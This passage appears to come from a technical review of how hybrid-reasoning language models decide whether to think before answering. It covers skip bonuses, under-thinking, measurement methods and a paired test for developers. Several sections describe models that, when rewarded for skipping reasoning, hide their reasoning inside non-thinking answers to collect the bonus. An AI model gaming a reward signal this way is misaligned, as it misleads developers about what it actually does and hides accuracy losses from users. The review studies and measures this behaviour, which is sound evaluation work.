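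- **Swapping activations.** The experimenters found eight directions per layer that separate the two modes, and replaced the trained model's activations along them with the original's. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain from training, and answers shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. The reverse swap gave the original model 50% of the gain. Eight random directions removed none of it, and the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22%.
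- **Blocking attention.** Information from the empty block can reach the answer only through attention. Blocking attention to it in the 5% of attention heads that attend to it most moved the original 8B model most of the way to thinking mode, with an α of 0.78. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads gave 0.03. In a separate test, copying the output of one such head from the trained model reproduced 44% of the activation shift.

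The swap is the most persuasive evidence because it connects the mode directly to accuracy. Its percentages are rough because each accuracy is calculated from only 180 answers.

The paper also suggests why a reward for correctness has this effect. Among the original model's answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones. GRPO reinforces that difference. A single gradient step moved the model toward thinking mode, while a step with the advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away.

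Hidden reasoning can therefore occur without a skip bonus. When the model chooses its own mode, a skip bonus can make the problem worse because it rewards the model for putting its reasoning under the non-thinking label. A model can also under-think even when its non-thinking answers contain reasoning. The trained 8B model reasoned in many of these answers and still scored 0.43, far below the original model's 0.74 when thinking openly.

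### Removing hidden reasoning can restore under-thinking

A length limit such as TNT's stops a model from getting the bonus for long hidden reasoning, but short answers still get it. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time by reasoning and 70% of the time with a short answer. Without the limit, hidden reasoning earns 1.7 and keeps accuracy at 90%. With the limit, a short answer earns 1.1 and thinking earns 0.9, so a model that maximizes reward gives the short answer and its accuracy falls to 70%.

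TNT's 1.5B model mostly avoided this by thinking more often. It skipped thinking on 20.7% of olympiad problems, compared with 46.8% for AutoThink's final model, and was about as accurate. The penalty of −2 may have made non-thinking answers too risky. The 7B version skipped thinking far more often, including on 58.3% of the Minerva science problems. Its accuracy on Minerva was 36.5%, compared with 38.0% for the original model, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Its accuracy rose on the other four sets.

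In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in models whose users select the mode. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 model on thinking and non-thinking examples, then looked for ways to keep reasoning out of the non-thinking answers. Their improved recipe used more examples and taught thinking before mixing in the other mode. On MATH500, it cut non-thinking answers from 1,086 to 586 tokens while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

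On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the new recipe also halved the length of non-thinking answers, but their accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. Thinking mode scored 84.7% with either recipe. Skipping reasoning on every question would therefore have lowered accuracy by less than four points with the old recipe and by about 24 with the new one. The recipes differed in several ways, so the loss may not come entirely from the missing reasoning. But a developer who had set a skip bonus using the old model's accuracies would have badly underestimated how much accuracy the new model loses when it skips reasoning.

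Reducing hidden reasoning can go along with higher accuracy. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while both modes shared the attention layers. A control token in the prompt selects one copy for the whole answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same Qwen3-4B model, this cut non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and raised their accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Thinking-mode accuracy stayed at about 60%. The fine-tuning examples included short, correct answers from a much larger model, which gave the non-thinking mode good direct solutions to learn from. But 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer, so some reasoning probably remains.

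### Four ways to measure it

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The answers | Reasoning that avoids the listed words | A stray "wait" in a plain solution |
| Length | The answers and a normal length for each problem | Short reasoning on easy problems | Long calculations, repetition |
| Likelihood | The original model's token probabilities in both modes | Reasoning written in the style of a direct answer | Text that only sounds like thinking |
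| Judge model | A second model and a definition of reasoning | Depends on the definition | Ordinary worked steps |

Answer length and reflective-word counts can disagree sharply about how much reasoning an answer contains. In *Path-Lock Expert*'s tests, the standard Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens but only 0.17 reflective words per non-thinking answer on AIME 2024, so the answers appear to contain extensive reasoning by length but almost none by word count. Length also depends on test conditions. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports 4,636 tokens for the same model, mode and problems, with similar accuracy.

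Judges are no more reliable when their definition of reasoning is broad. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort answers into those with no reasoning, those with reasoning inside the thinking block, and those with reasoning outside it. The judge placed 92% to 100% of Qwen3's non-thinking answers in the last group, which the paper presents as confirmation that its keyword counts reflect real reasoning. But Qwen3-8B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH500 contained only 113 keywords in total, so at least three quarters of the answers had none, yet the judge put 92% of that model's answers in the last group. Its definition includes any visible chain of thought, which covers the worked solution that a non-thinking answer normally contains.

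The likelihood measure looks the most useful of the four for monitoring a skip bonus, because it compares the answer with the same model's behaviour in each mode and doesn't depend on a word list. But it requires access to token probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack, and it doesn't show whether the hidden text improved the answer.

Any of these measures could become less reliable if the developer includes it in the reward. For example, penalizing "wait" would favour answers that reason without using the word. *Path-Lock Expert*'s training data excluded non-thinking examples with reflective words, which partly explains its low keyword counts. TNT trains against length and checks the result with keywords, so its test is at least separate from the reward.

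## Whether models can tell hard problems from easy ones before reasoning

A bonus for skipping reasoning does far more damage when a model cannot tell hard problems from easy ones, so the risk depends on how well the model can judge a problem's difficulty from the question alone.

A model deciding whether to reason needs to predict the gain from reasoning, p_T − p_N, which a problem's difficulty only roughly indicates. A problem with p_N = 0.30 and p_T = 0.95 looks easy when success is measured with thinking on, but reasoning accounts for 0.65 of that 0.95. Most of the evidence is about difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence of whether models can predict the gain.

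### Skip rates that follow difficulty

Before AutoThink training, the model skipped reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, whichever prompt Tu and colleagues used. After all three training stages, it skipped less often as problems got harder, across eight levels of MATH500 difficulty.

The trained model's accuracy in each mode also suggests that it can tell hard problems from easy ones. On MATH, its non-thinking answers were right 90.1% of the time and its thinking answers 56.4%. Since its overall accuracy was 84.0%, it must have skipped thinking on about 82% of attempts, mostly on easier problems. About half of its mistakes came after skipping. Few of these can be blamed on the choice of mode, because the model reasons so much in its non-thinking answers that forcing it to skip every time lowered its MATH accuracy by only 0.3 points.

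Tu and colleagues defined the eight levels by how often the original model solved each problem in 16 attempts with thinking on. The falling skip rate therefore shows that the model learned to recognise problems it often fails even when it reasons, which is a different skill from recognising problems where reasoning improves its chance of success.

Kim and colleagues looked for a signal in the mode token itself. They took a 1.5B model that they had fine-tuned to use both modes, before any RPO training, and read off the probability it gave to the skip token on each MATH500 problem. The model then skipped whenever that probability reached a threshold:

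| Threshold | Problems skipped, of 500 | Accuracy on skipped problems | Accuracy on the rest, with thinking | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 0 | – | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 0.75 | 62 | 93.6% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| 0.70 | 155 | 89.7% | 78.8% | 82.2% |

The skipped problems were clearly easier than the rest. If non-thinking answers were as accurate as the original model's (67.2%), skipping reasoning on the same numbers of problems at random would give about 81.6% and 78.5% overall. Using the signal therefore gives accuracy two to four points higher than random skipping here. The results are also sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it by 0.05 more than doubled the number of skipped problems and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

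### Recognising a problem set is easier than recognising a problem

A model can reason more on AIME than on MATH500 just by recognising the style of olympiad problems, even if it can't tell which AIME problems need reasoning. Comparing the model's choices with random choices at the same skip rate separates the two abilities. The last column below gives this comparison for three models that Kim and colleagues trained with RPO, using each model's accuracy with and without reasoning before training. Exaone is a model family from LG.

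| Model and problem set | Always thinking | Never thinking | Skip rate after RPO | Accuracy after RPO | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 75.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 43.6% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 91.1% | 73.0% | 68.2% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 45.6% | 12.3% | 6.2% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
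| Exaone4-1.2B, MATH500 | 91.0% | 75.6% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 54.0% | 21.9% | 78.1% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

Qwen3-8B skipped reasoning much less often on AIME than on MATH500, so it could distinguish the two sets to some extent. Within AIME, its choices of which problems to skip were no better than chance, and skipping lowered its score by more than 21 points compared with always thinking. Qwen3-1.7B separated the two sets almost perfectly, but its choices within MATH500 were little better than chance. Exaone4-1.2B skipped slightly more often on AIME, the harder set. It scored higher than it would have by skipping at random, but this may be because fine-tuning improved its answers without reasoning, as it did by about six points in a second version of the model.

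A threshold test on the trained Qwen3-8B is more worrying. With the threshold at 0.90, the model skipped reasoning 40% of the time and averaged 63.0% over MATH500 and two years of AIME, compared with 77.3% when forced to think every time. Skipping therefore lowered accuracy on the skipped problems by about 36 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 made the model skip another 22% of problems but reduced the average by only 2.2 more points, or about 10 points on the newly skipped problems. Skipping thus did far more harm on problems with skip probabilities above 0.90 than on those between 0.60 and 0.90, the opposite of what a useful signal would produce.

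RPO involves very little training, with fewer than 60 updates to a single token's probability, so a model that chooses poorly after RPO might learn to choose better with more training.

### Carrying the choice over to other subjects

AdaptThink's MMLU result is the best evidence that a learned choice about when to reason carries over from mathematics to other subjects. Both models skipped reasoning on about 16% of the questions without losing accuracy overall.

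That is weak evidence about which questions the models answered without reasoning. Never thinking lowers the original 7B model's accuracy by 12.2 points, so skipping reasoning on a random 16% of the questions would lower it by only about two, and a small improvement on the remaining questions would hide that. For the 1.5B model, random skipping would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points, while training raised it by 6.5. Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the models skipped reasoning on the right questions.

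Kim and colleagues also used RPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics alone, then tested it on programming problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the two, the trained model scored 53.8% when forced to think and 35.0% when forced to skip. When allowed to choose, it thought 61% of the time and scored 45.4%. Thinking on a random 61% of problems would give about 46.5%, so the model's choices on the new subjects were no better than chance. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold or training checkpoint separately for each kind of task, which a developer can do only for tasks known in advance.

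### Signals available before the first step

Poor choices could mean that training failed to use information the model already had. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, looked for that information directly. They started from early exit, a family of methods that check a model's reasoning at intervals and stop it once the answer seems settled. Tan and colleagues argue that choosing a mode at the start is harder because the choice must be based on the question alone, while early-exit methods can also use the reasoning so far. They did not run the two tasks side by side to test this.

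The experiment applied early-exit signals at step zero, replacing the reasoning with a stock sentence saying that the thinking was over. Each question had one thinking answer and one non-thinking answer, and the signal determined which one was used. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond, where thinking scored 47.5% and non-thinking 19.2%. The last column again shows random choice at the same skip rate.

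| Method | Signal | Skip rate | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptConf | The model's stated confidence | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Dynasor-CoT | Agreement among three immediate answers | 53.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Pre-Judge | The model's reply when asked if slow thinking is needed | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| ProbeConf | Internal activations | 6.6% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| DEER | Token probabilities of an immediate answer | 4.0% | 47.0% | 46.4% |
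| Entropy | Spread of the model's output probabilities | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

The three methods that rely on what the model writes did no better than chance, and with 198 questions, differences of two or three points in either direction could be luck. Asking a model whether it needs to think is apparently a poor way to decide whether it should. The internal signals did better, and Entropy skipped reasoning on more than a quarter of the questions with no loss of accuracy. But Tan and colleagues picked the best threshold for each internal signal by hand after seeing the results, so the results overstate how well all three would work in practice. A developer would have to set the threshold beforehand, and Tan and colleagues found that the best value varied unpredictably between models and tasks.

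ProbeConf is the most direct attempt to estimate difficulty from a model's internal activations. A small network takes the last layer's activations at the last token before the answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. For the 7B model, its predictions were off by an average of 13 percentage points on MATH-500, the source of its training data, and 53 on GPQA Diamond. The model got only 19.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions right without thinking, so predictions that were too low can account for at most about 19 of the 53 points. The rest must come from predictions that were too high, so on these unfamiliar questions the probe mostly erred in the direction that leads to under-thinking.

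The methods' advantage over random choice also depended on model size. Every method beat random choice on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model the margins shrank, and even ProbeConf, the best method there, sometimes fell below random. On the 32B model, choosing between thinking and non-thinking modes hardly mattered, because closing the thinking block did not stop the reasoning. Its non-thinking answers on AIME 2025 averaged 13,933 tokens, more than the 11,155 it used with thinking on.

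### Questions that look easy

A skip bonus is most dangerous on questions whose wording suggests a quick answer. The MISSISSIPPI problem is one example. Kim and colleagues give another from their training set, which asks how many positive integers n up to 2024 make n² + n + 1 divisible by 7. The question fits on one line, but n can leave a remainder of either 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and Qwen3-8B typically finds only one of these when it answers directly.

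In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on a class of such questions, sums in unusual number bases. The models included the 1.5B model that AdaptThink starts from, and none had received a skip bonus. All of them wrote some reasoning, but they could either work straight through or stop to check and reconsider. The first word of the reasoning largely determined which they did. An opening such as "Okay" or "Alright" led to checking, while "To" led to a short, direct chain.

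One question was 66 + 50 in base 7. Without intervention, the 8B model added the digits in each column and worked out the carry correctly, but put it in the wrong place and answered 116. When the experimenters made its reasoning start with "Okay", it converted both numbers to decimal, got 83, converted that back to the correct answer, 146, and confirmed it by adding directly in base 7.

On these sums the models mostly worked straight through by default. Nguyen and colleagues report that forcing them to check raised accuracy by "up to 60%", which is the maximum gain, not a typical one. The figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting accuracy of 30%, the first would raise accuracy to 90% and the second to 48%.

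The same models deliberated at length over capital cities, which made their answers worse. Asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5B model answered Athens when its reasoning began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when it began with "Okay". By default, then, the models reasoned too little about base-7 sums and too much about capitals. They may under-think the sums because adding two small numbers resembles thousands of easy sums in the training data, and the words "base-7" do too little to change their approach.

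Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model's choice of strategy depends more on superficial wording than on the structure of the problem. Most of their evidence from these models concerns the opening words of the model's own reasoning. In a separate experiment that varied the question, they trained two small models on chains of equations in which the first step was to choose between two branches, only one of which led to the requested variable. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which branch the model chose, and by the end of training the models were highly confident whether their choices were right or wrong.

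A short explanation before the choice helped a great deal. When the training solutions listed the variables that the target depended on before naming the branch, the larger model got 80% of problems right on the first attempt and the smaller one 93%. Results from repeated attempts also stopped getting worse as training went on. AdaptThink-style hybrid models can't explain first, because their first token fixes the mode. A model that could write a sentence about the problem before choosing might choose better, though it would use a few more tokens on every question.

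### What the training labels measure

Some training methods need to measure how hard each problem is, and many use the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, used the pass rate to train a model that answers questions about images. The training favoured shorter correct answers when most answers to a question were right, and correct answers longer than the failed ones when most were wrong.

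Chen and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to sort the trained model's failures by cause. Of 3,657 failures, 48% came from misreading the image and 14% from missing knowledge, compared with 20% from faulty reasoning. A low pass rate therefore often marks a question that more reasoning would not help the model answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that pass rate alone is not enough to decide how long a model should reason.

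Perception failures were about as long as correct answers, with medians of 216 and 214 tokens. Knowledge failures were about a third longer, although part of the paper's argument is that they were also about as long as correct answers. Length is also weak evidence of what further reasoning would have achieved, and an ablation gives better evidence. When the researchers trained for longer and let easy questions dominate, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on benchmarks that mainly test perception and by 12.2 points on those that mainly test reasoning.

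Mistaking a blurry image for a hard problem leads to over-thinking, but mistaking a problem that needs reasoning for an easy one matters more for skip bonuses. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time with thinking on, the problem counts as easy by pass rate, even if the model would solve it only 30% of the time without thinking. *When2Think* and the tool-calling method of Ge and colleagues both encourage short reasoning more strongly on problems with high pass rates. On a problem like this one, they would encourage short reasoning where reasoning is most useful, and only the reward for correctness would counteract that.

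Comparing the two modes on each problem avoids this error. Kim and colleagues built RPO's training set that way. They called a problem easy when direct answers succeeded more than 75% of the time, and hard when thinking succeeded more often than skipping but less than half the time. They then checked the labels by running Qwen3-8B in both modes:

| Label | Only thinking right | Only skipping right | Both right | Both wrong |
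|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.2% | 1.8% | 89.5% | 5.5% |
| Hard | 45.7% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 43.4% |

These labels accurately reflect how much reasoning helps. Among the easy problems, those the model solved only with reasoning barely outnumber those it solved only without it, so most of the former are probably due to chance. Yet after training on this set, the same model did no better than chance at choosing when to reason on AIME, so good labels were not enough.

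Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with a simpler method. They sampled answers with and without reasoning for each training problem, kept the correct ones from whichever mode did better, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The 1.5B model skipped reasoning on 8.8% of GSM8K, 33.4% of MATH500 and 21.0% of AIME 2024, so it reasoned most often on grade-school arithmetic. The 7B model did better, with skip rates of 66.5%, 64.8% and 10.0%, but its rates on the first two sets were nearly the same. AdaptThink trained the same starting models on the same problems with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and its skip rates fell from each set to the next at both sizes.

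## Detecting under-thinking by running each problem in both modes

When a model chooses its own mode, each attempt shows only how it did in that mode. The paired mode test forces the other mode on the same problem, which directly measures how much accuracy the model loses by skipping reasoning. Several papers instead compare accuracy on problems the model answered without reasoning with accuracy on problems it reasoned about, which cannot measure that loss.

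### Accuracy by chosen mode

On MATH, AutoThink's 1.5B model got 90.1% of its non-thinking answers right, but only 56.4% of its thinking answers. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. Their version trained from DeepScaleR-Preview has a similar gap, 89.2% versus 63.9%. Thinking is very unlikely to make a model 34 points worse at mathematics, so most of the gap must come from differences between the problems answered in each mode.

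Accuracy by chosen mode can be the same whether skipping reasoning loses many right answers or none. Suppose a model skips reasoning on 800 of 1,000 problems and gets 90% of those 800 right. If thinking would also have solved 90% of them, skipping lost no right answers, but if thinking would have solved 99%, skipping lost 72.

Tu and colleagues also ran the trained model on every problem with each kind of prompt. It scored 84.4% on MATH with the standard prompt, which normally leads to thinking, and 83.7% when forced to skip. The accuracy gap between the modes was 34 points when the model chose which one to use, but only 0.7 points when both were run on the same problems.

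Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), who described routing collapse in *Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation*, also rely on accuracy by chosen mode. Their 1.5B model picks one of three modes: NoThink, Short or Long. Early in training, when they forced the mode, Long was the most accurate. Later, when the model chose for itself, NoThink and Short were both more accurate than Long. This is good evidence that the model sorted problems by difficulty. Its choices also followed the official difficulty levels of MATH-500.

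Yet the model scored 78.2% on MATH-500, below the untrained model's 79.6%, while a version trained to use only Long did at least as well as the untrained model. A model can therefore sort problems well enough to reverse the accuracies of its modes and still lose a point or two of accuracy by reasoning too little. Xu and colleagues also treat higher accuracy in non-thinking mode as a sign of good mode choice, but this pattern doesn't rule out under-thinking.

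### Counting what thinking fixes and what it spoils

The paired mode test starts from the problems that the model chose to skip. The evaluator forces thinking on each one and compares the two answers. If thinking fixes f wrong answers and spoils s right ones among n skipped problems, then

net loss from skipping = (f − s) / n

Here is an invented example with 600 skipped problems, 60 of which the model got wrong:

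| | Thinking right | Thinking wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping right | 530 | 10 | 540 |
| Skipping wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 580 | 20 | 600 |

Thinking corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 10 correct answers wrong, so skipping it causes a net loss of 40 correct answers out of 600, or 6.7 percentage points. An evaluator who re-ran only the 60 problems answered wrong without thinking would find the 50 corrections, miss the 10 new errors and report a loss of 8.3 points.

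McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be luck. It uses only the 60 problems on which the modes disagree. If neither mode were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million tries. The standard error of the net loss is

√(f + s − (f − s)²/n) / n

which is 1.3 points here, for a 95% interval of about 4.2 to 9.1 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, computes McNemar's test exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and approximately when there are more. It also gives an interval for the difference.

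Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes many problems. If the modes disagree on 10% of skipped problems, an evaluator who collects one answer per problem in each mode needs about 2,000 skipped problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. With 500 skipped problems, the smallest loss the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about four points.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives a table of this kind for models that judge other models' answers. In its reasoning category, both modes were right on 79.85% of items and both were wrong on 1.86%. Only thinking mode was right on 16.58%, and only non-thinking mode on 1.72%. Thinking therefore corrected about 90% of the judgements that non-thinking mode got wrong, spoiled about 2% of those it got right, and raised accuracy by 14.9 points. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorted questions the same way and found that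 thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled for both models it tested. The experimenters set the mode in these studies, so the results show how much accuracy a model could lose by choosing the wrong mode, but not how well any model chooses.

### RPO's re-run of wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used a partial version of the test on RPO's starting point, the 1.5B model that skips when its probability for the skip token reaches a threshold. They took each problem the model got wrong, forced the opposite mode, and sorted the errors into three groups:

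- "False-SHORT", a harmful skip. The model skipped, and thinking would have succeeded.
- "False-LONG", which they call wasteful. The model thought and failed, and skipping would have succeeded. Asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, the model drifted into the formula for a sum of squares when it thought, but answered 55 when it skipped.
- Both wrong. The model failed in either mode.

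The table shows their counts for the 500 MATH500 problems next to the number of wrong answers in each mode, calculated from the accuracies they report elsewhere in the paper.

| Threshold | Problems skipped | Wrong after skipping | "False-SHORT" | Wrong after thinking | "False-LONG" | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 62 | 4 | 4 | 77 | 77 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 155 | 16 | 16 | 73 | 73 | 0 |

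Kim and colleagues conclude that harmful skips are rare and that the model errs on the side of caution. But the counts equal the total number of errors in each mode. Taken literally, they mean that the opposite mode solved every problem the model got wrong, so a 1.5B model that always chose the right mode would score 100% on MATH500. This is hard to believe, because Kim and colleagues describe a problem that failed in both modes at the 0.70 threshold, and even the stronger Qwen3-8B failed in both modes on 25% of their medium-difficulty training problems. Most likely, the counts record only which mode each wrong answer came from. If so, they only measure accuracy by chosen mode and cannot support the conclusion about caution.

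The accuracies in the paper allow a better estimate. The model solved 418 of the 500 problems when it always thought. At the 0.70 threshold, it solved 272 of the 345 problems it thought about. If it gave the same answers to those 345 in both runs, thinking must have solved 146 of the 155 skipped problems, compared with 139 by skipping. The net loss is then seven problems, or 4.5 points on the skipped ones, which is less than half the loss implied by 16 harmful skips. Even if thinking really did fix all 16, it must also have got nine problems wrong that skipping got right, and a split of 16 to 9 is well within chance. At the 0.75 threshold, the same calculation gives 57 right by thinking and 58 by skipping, so skipping did not lower accuracy.

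This shortcut works whenever a paper gives accuracy with forced thinking, accuracy with free choice and the skip rate. Subtracting the free-choice accuracy from the forced-thinking accuracy and dividing by the skip rate gives the average loss on the skipped problems. For Qwen3-8B after RPO training, which skipped thinking 55% of the time in mathematics, the loss is about 28 points. The shortcut assumes that the model thinks equally well whether it chose to think or was forced to, and it doesn't show which problems the loss came from.

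### Hybrid Accuracy

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, propose a score called Hybrid Accuracy for how often a model picks the right mode. The evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Force each mode on every problem and sample N answers per mode.
2. Score the answers, by checking the result where there is a definite one and with a reward model otherwise.
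3. Average the scores for each mode. The mode with the higher average is the preferred mode for that problem.
4. If the averages are equal, or differ by less than a set margin, make the mode with the shorter answers the preferred one.
5. Let the model choose its own mode, and report the share of problems on which it chose the preferred one.

The method's advantages are that it samples each mode several times, covers right answers as well as wrong ones, and works on open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues also say that the score agrees closely with human experts' judgement.

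Hybrid Accuracy has a serious weakness as a test for under-thinking because it gives every wrong choice of mode the same weight. Suppose one model thinks unnecessarily on 20 of 100 problems, and another skips thinking on 20 problems where it would raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. Both get a Hybrid Accuracy of 80%, but the first model only wastes tokens, while the second loses 12 right answers on average.

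The rule for near-ties favours skipping, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to save computation, since thinking that gains almost nothing earns no credit. But with a margin of 0.2, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their training reward, a skip would count as correct even if it lowered the chance of success by 19 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of both modes and then trained them by reinforcement learning. They report that the score on MATH500 rose from 41.4% to 54.4% for the 1.5B model and from 34.2% to 71.9% for the 7B model. Flipping a coin for each problem would score 50%, so the 1.5B model ended only slightly above chance.

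The 7B model had a high thinking rate at every difficulty level before reinforcement learning. If it thought on every problem, its score of 34.2% means thinking was the preferred mode on about a third of them, and always skipping would have scored about 66%. Much of the rise to 71.9% could then come from skipping more often, although the preferred modes may also have changed during training. A developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the mismatches on the remaining 28% of problems are wasted thinking or harmful skips.

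### Luck in the first answer

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem with or without thinking, retrying its wrong answers with thinking will fix about half of them by luck alone, as many as retrying without thinking would.

A second run in non-thinking mode serves as a control for luck. On a problem with success rate p_N, the repeat turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability (1 − p_N) × p_N and a right answer into a wrong one with the same probability, so fixes and spoiled answers cancel on average. The count of fixes therefore needs correcting for luck, but the net loss, which is fixes minus spoiled answers, does not. In the example with 600 skipped problems, suppose the non-thinking repeat fixes 15 of the 60 wrong answers and spoils 15 of the right ones. Thinking then fixes 35 more than the repeat and spoils 5 fewer, for the same net difference of 40.

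A model's answers can vary enough between identical runs to affect a comparison of the two modes. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so should give the same answer each time. Nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of these changes came from the server processing requests together, but 2% of the verdicts changed even when the experimenters sent requests one at a time. When they compared estimated solve rates instead of single verdicts, the number of changes fell from nine to one in the first direction and from six to zero in the second.

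Totals can stay steady while individual results change. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. Noise this large will produce many single examples of "wrong without thinking, right with it."

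Sampling each mode several times gives a usable estimate for each problem and makes the average more precise. Suppose 200 skipped problems have success rates of around 0.7 without thinking and 0.8 with it, and the gain from thinking varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. One answer per mode gives a standard error of about 4.5 points on the net loss, so a ten-point loss is only just detectable. Eight answers per mode reduce the standard error to about 2.1 points. Further sampling can't bring it below 1.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which problems are in the set. After eight or so answers, adding problems is usually a better use of computation than adding samples.

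*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with a model playing a game. To find out whether a correction helps, the experimenters restore the game to a chosen point and sample ten continuations with the correction and ten without. A paired mode test for agents could similarly restore the task to just before the model skipped its reasoning, then sample continuations in both modes.

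### When training has changed the modes themselves

Forced thinking shows what the trained model can do now. If training has weakened its thinking, the paired test will underestimate what the user has lost, so the original model's thinking mode belongs in the comparison too. Kim and colleagues give the figures needed for two models, averaged over MATH500 and two years of AIME:

| Model | Original, thinking | After RPO, forced to think | After RPO, free choice | Loss from weaker thinking | Loss from mode choice |
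|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Exaone4-1.2B, second version | 62.9% | 60.8% | 58.0% | 2.1 | 2.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the loss comes from mode choice. For Exaone, an evaluator who compared only the trained model's own modes would miss more than two fifths of the loss.

A model may still reason when forced into the mode meant to skip reasoning, which makes the two modes harder to compare. Forcing AutoThink's trained model to skip reasoning saved only 21% of its tokens on MATH, compared with 78% for the original model, so the 0.7-point difference in accuracy between modes doesn't show that the trained model can manage without reasoning. Evaluators can detect this problem by reporting token counts for both modes.

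In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) measured the same blurring inside the network. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in non-thinking mode only, and the average distance between its internal states in the two modes shrank by more than half, mainly because the non-thinking state moved toward the thinking one. Shifting the model's activations back during generation partly undid this. Across nine trained models, the shift removed an average of 54.5% of the accuracy that training had added in non-thinking mode. An evaluator with access to the weights could use this shift to estimate how a model performs with less hidden reasoning. The shift also made the models repeat themselves more, so some of the lost accuracy could come from damage to the model, although the same shift in a random direction had almost no effect.

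Token limits can bias the test against thinking. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that accuracies in the two modes are comparable only if both produce a final answer about equally often. In its AIME comparisons, the rate of final answers was less than two percentage points lower with thinking, because more of those responses reached the limit. A tighter limit could widen that gap and make useful reasoning look harmful.

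### A protocol for developers

A developer with 500 or more problems and access to both modes could run the test as follows.

1. Write down the token limit, the sampling settings and the largest acceptable loss before running anything. If the system has an adjustable skip threshold, choose it on separate problems. *ThinkRouter* (2026), which switches between written reasoning and reasoning in internal vectors, set aside ten problems per benchmark for this and left them out of its results.
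2. Run the original model 16 times in each mode on every problem, and use half of these answers to sort the problems into a few broad groups. One group should hold problems that thinking usually solves and direct answers usually don't. Others can hold problems that both modes solve, problems that neither solves, and the rest. Keep the other half of the answers for the comparison in step 5, because a group chosen for its large gains will contain some that were luck.
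3. Include problems that look easier than they are, such as the base-7 sums on which Nguyen and colleagues exposed under-thinking by forcing the model to check its work.
4. Let the trained model choose its own mode eight times per problem, then force each mode eight times. The forced non-thinking answers also serve as the control for luck.
5. Calculate the results below for each group and for the whole set. Weight the groups by their share of real traffic if the aim is to estimate the effect on users.

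| What to report | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Skip rate | Share of free choices that were non-thinking |
| Accuracy lost by skipping | Average over problems of (skip rate on the problem) × (p_T − p_N) |
| Loss per skipped answer | The accuracy lost, divided by the skip rate |
| Wasted thinking | Tokens spent thinking on problems where p_T is no higher than p_N |
| Change in thinking mode | Trained model's forced-thinking accuracy minus the original's |
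| Signs of blurred modes | Tokens per answer and share of unfinished answers, in each forced mode |

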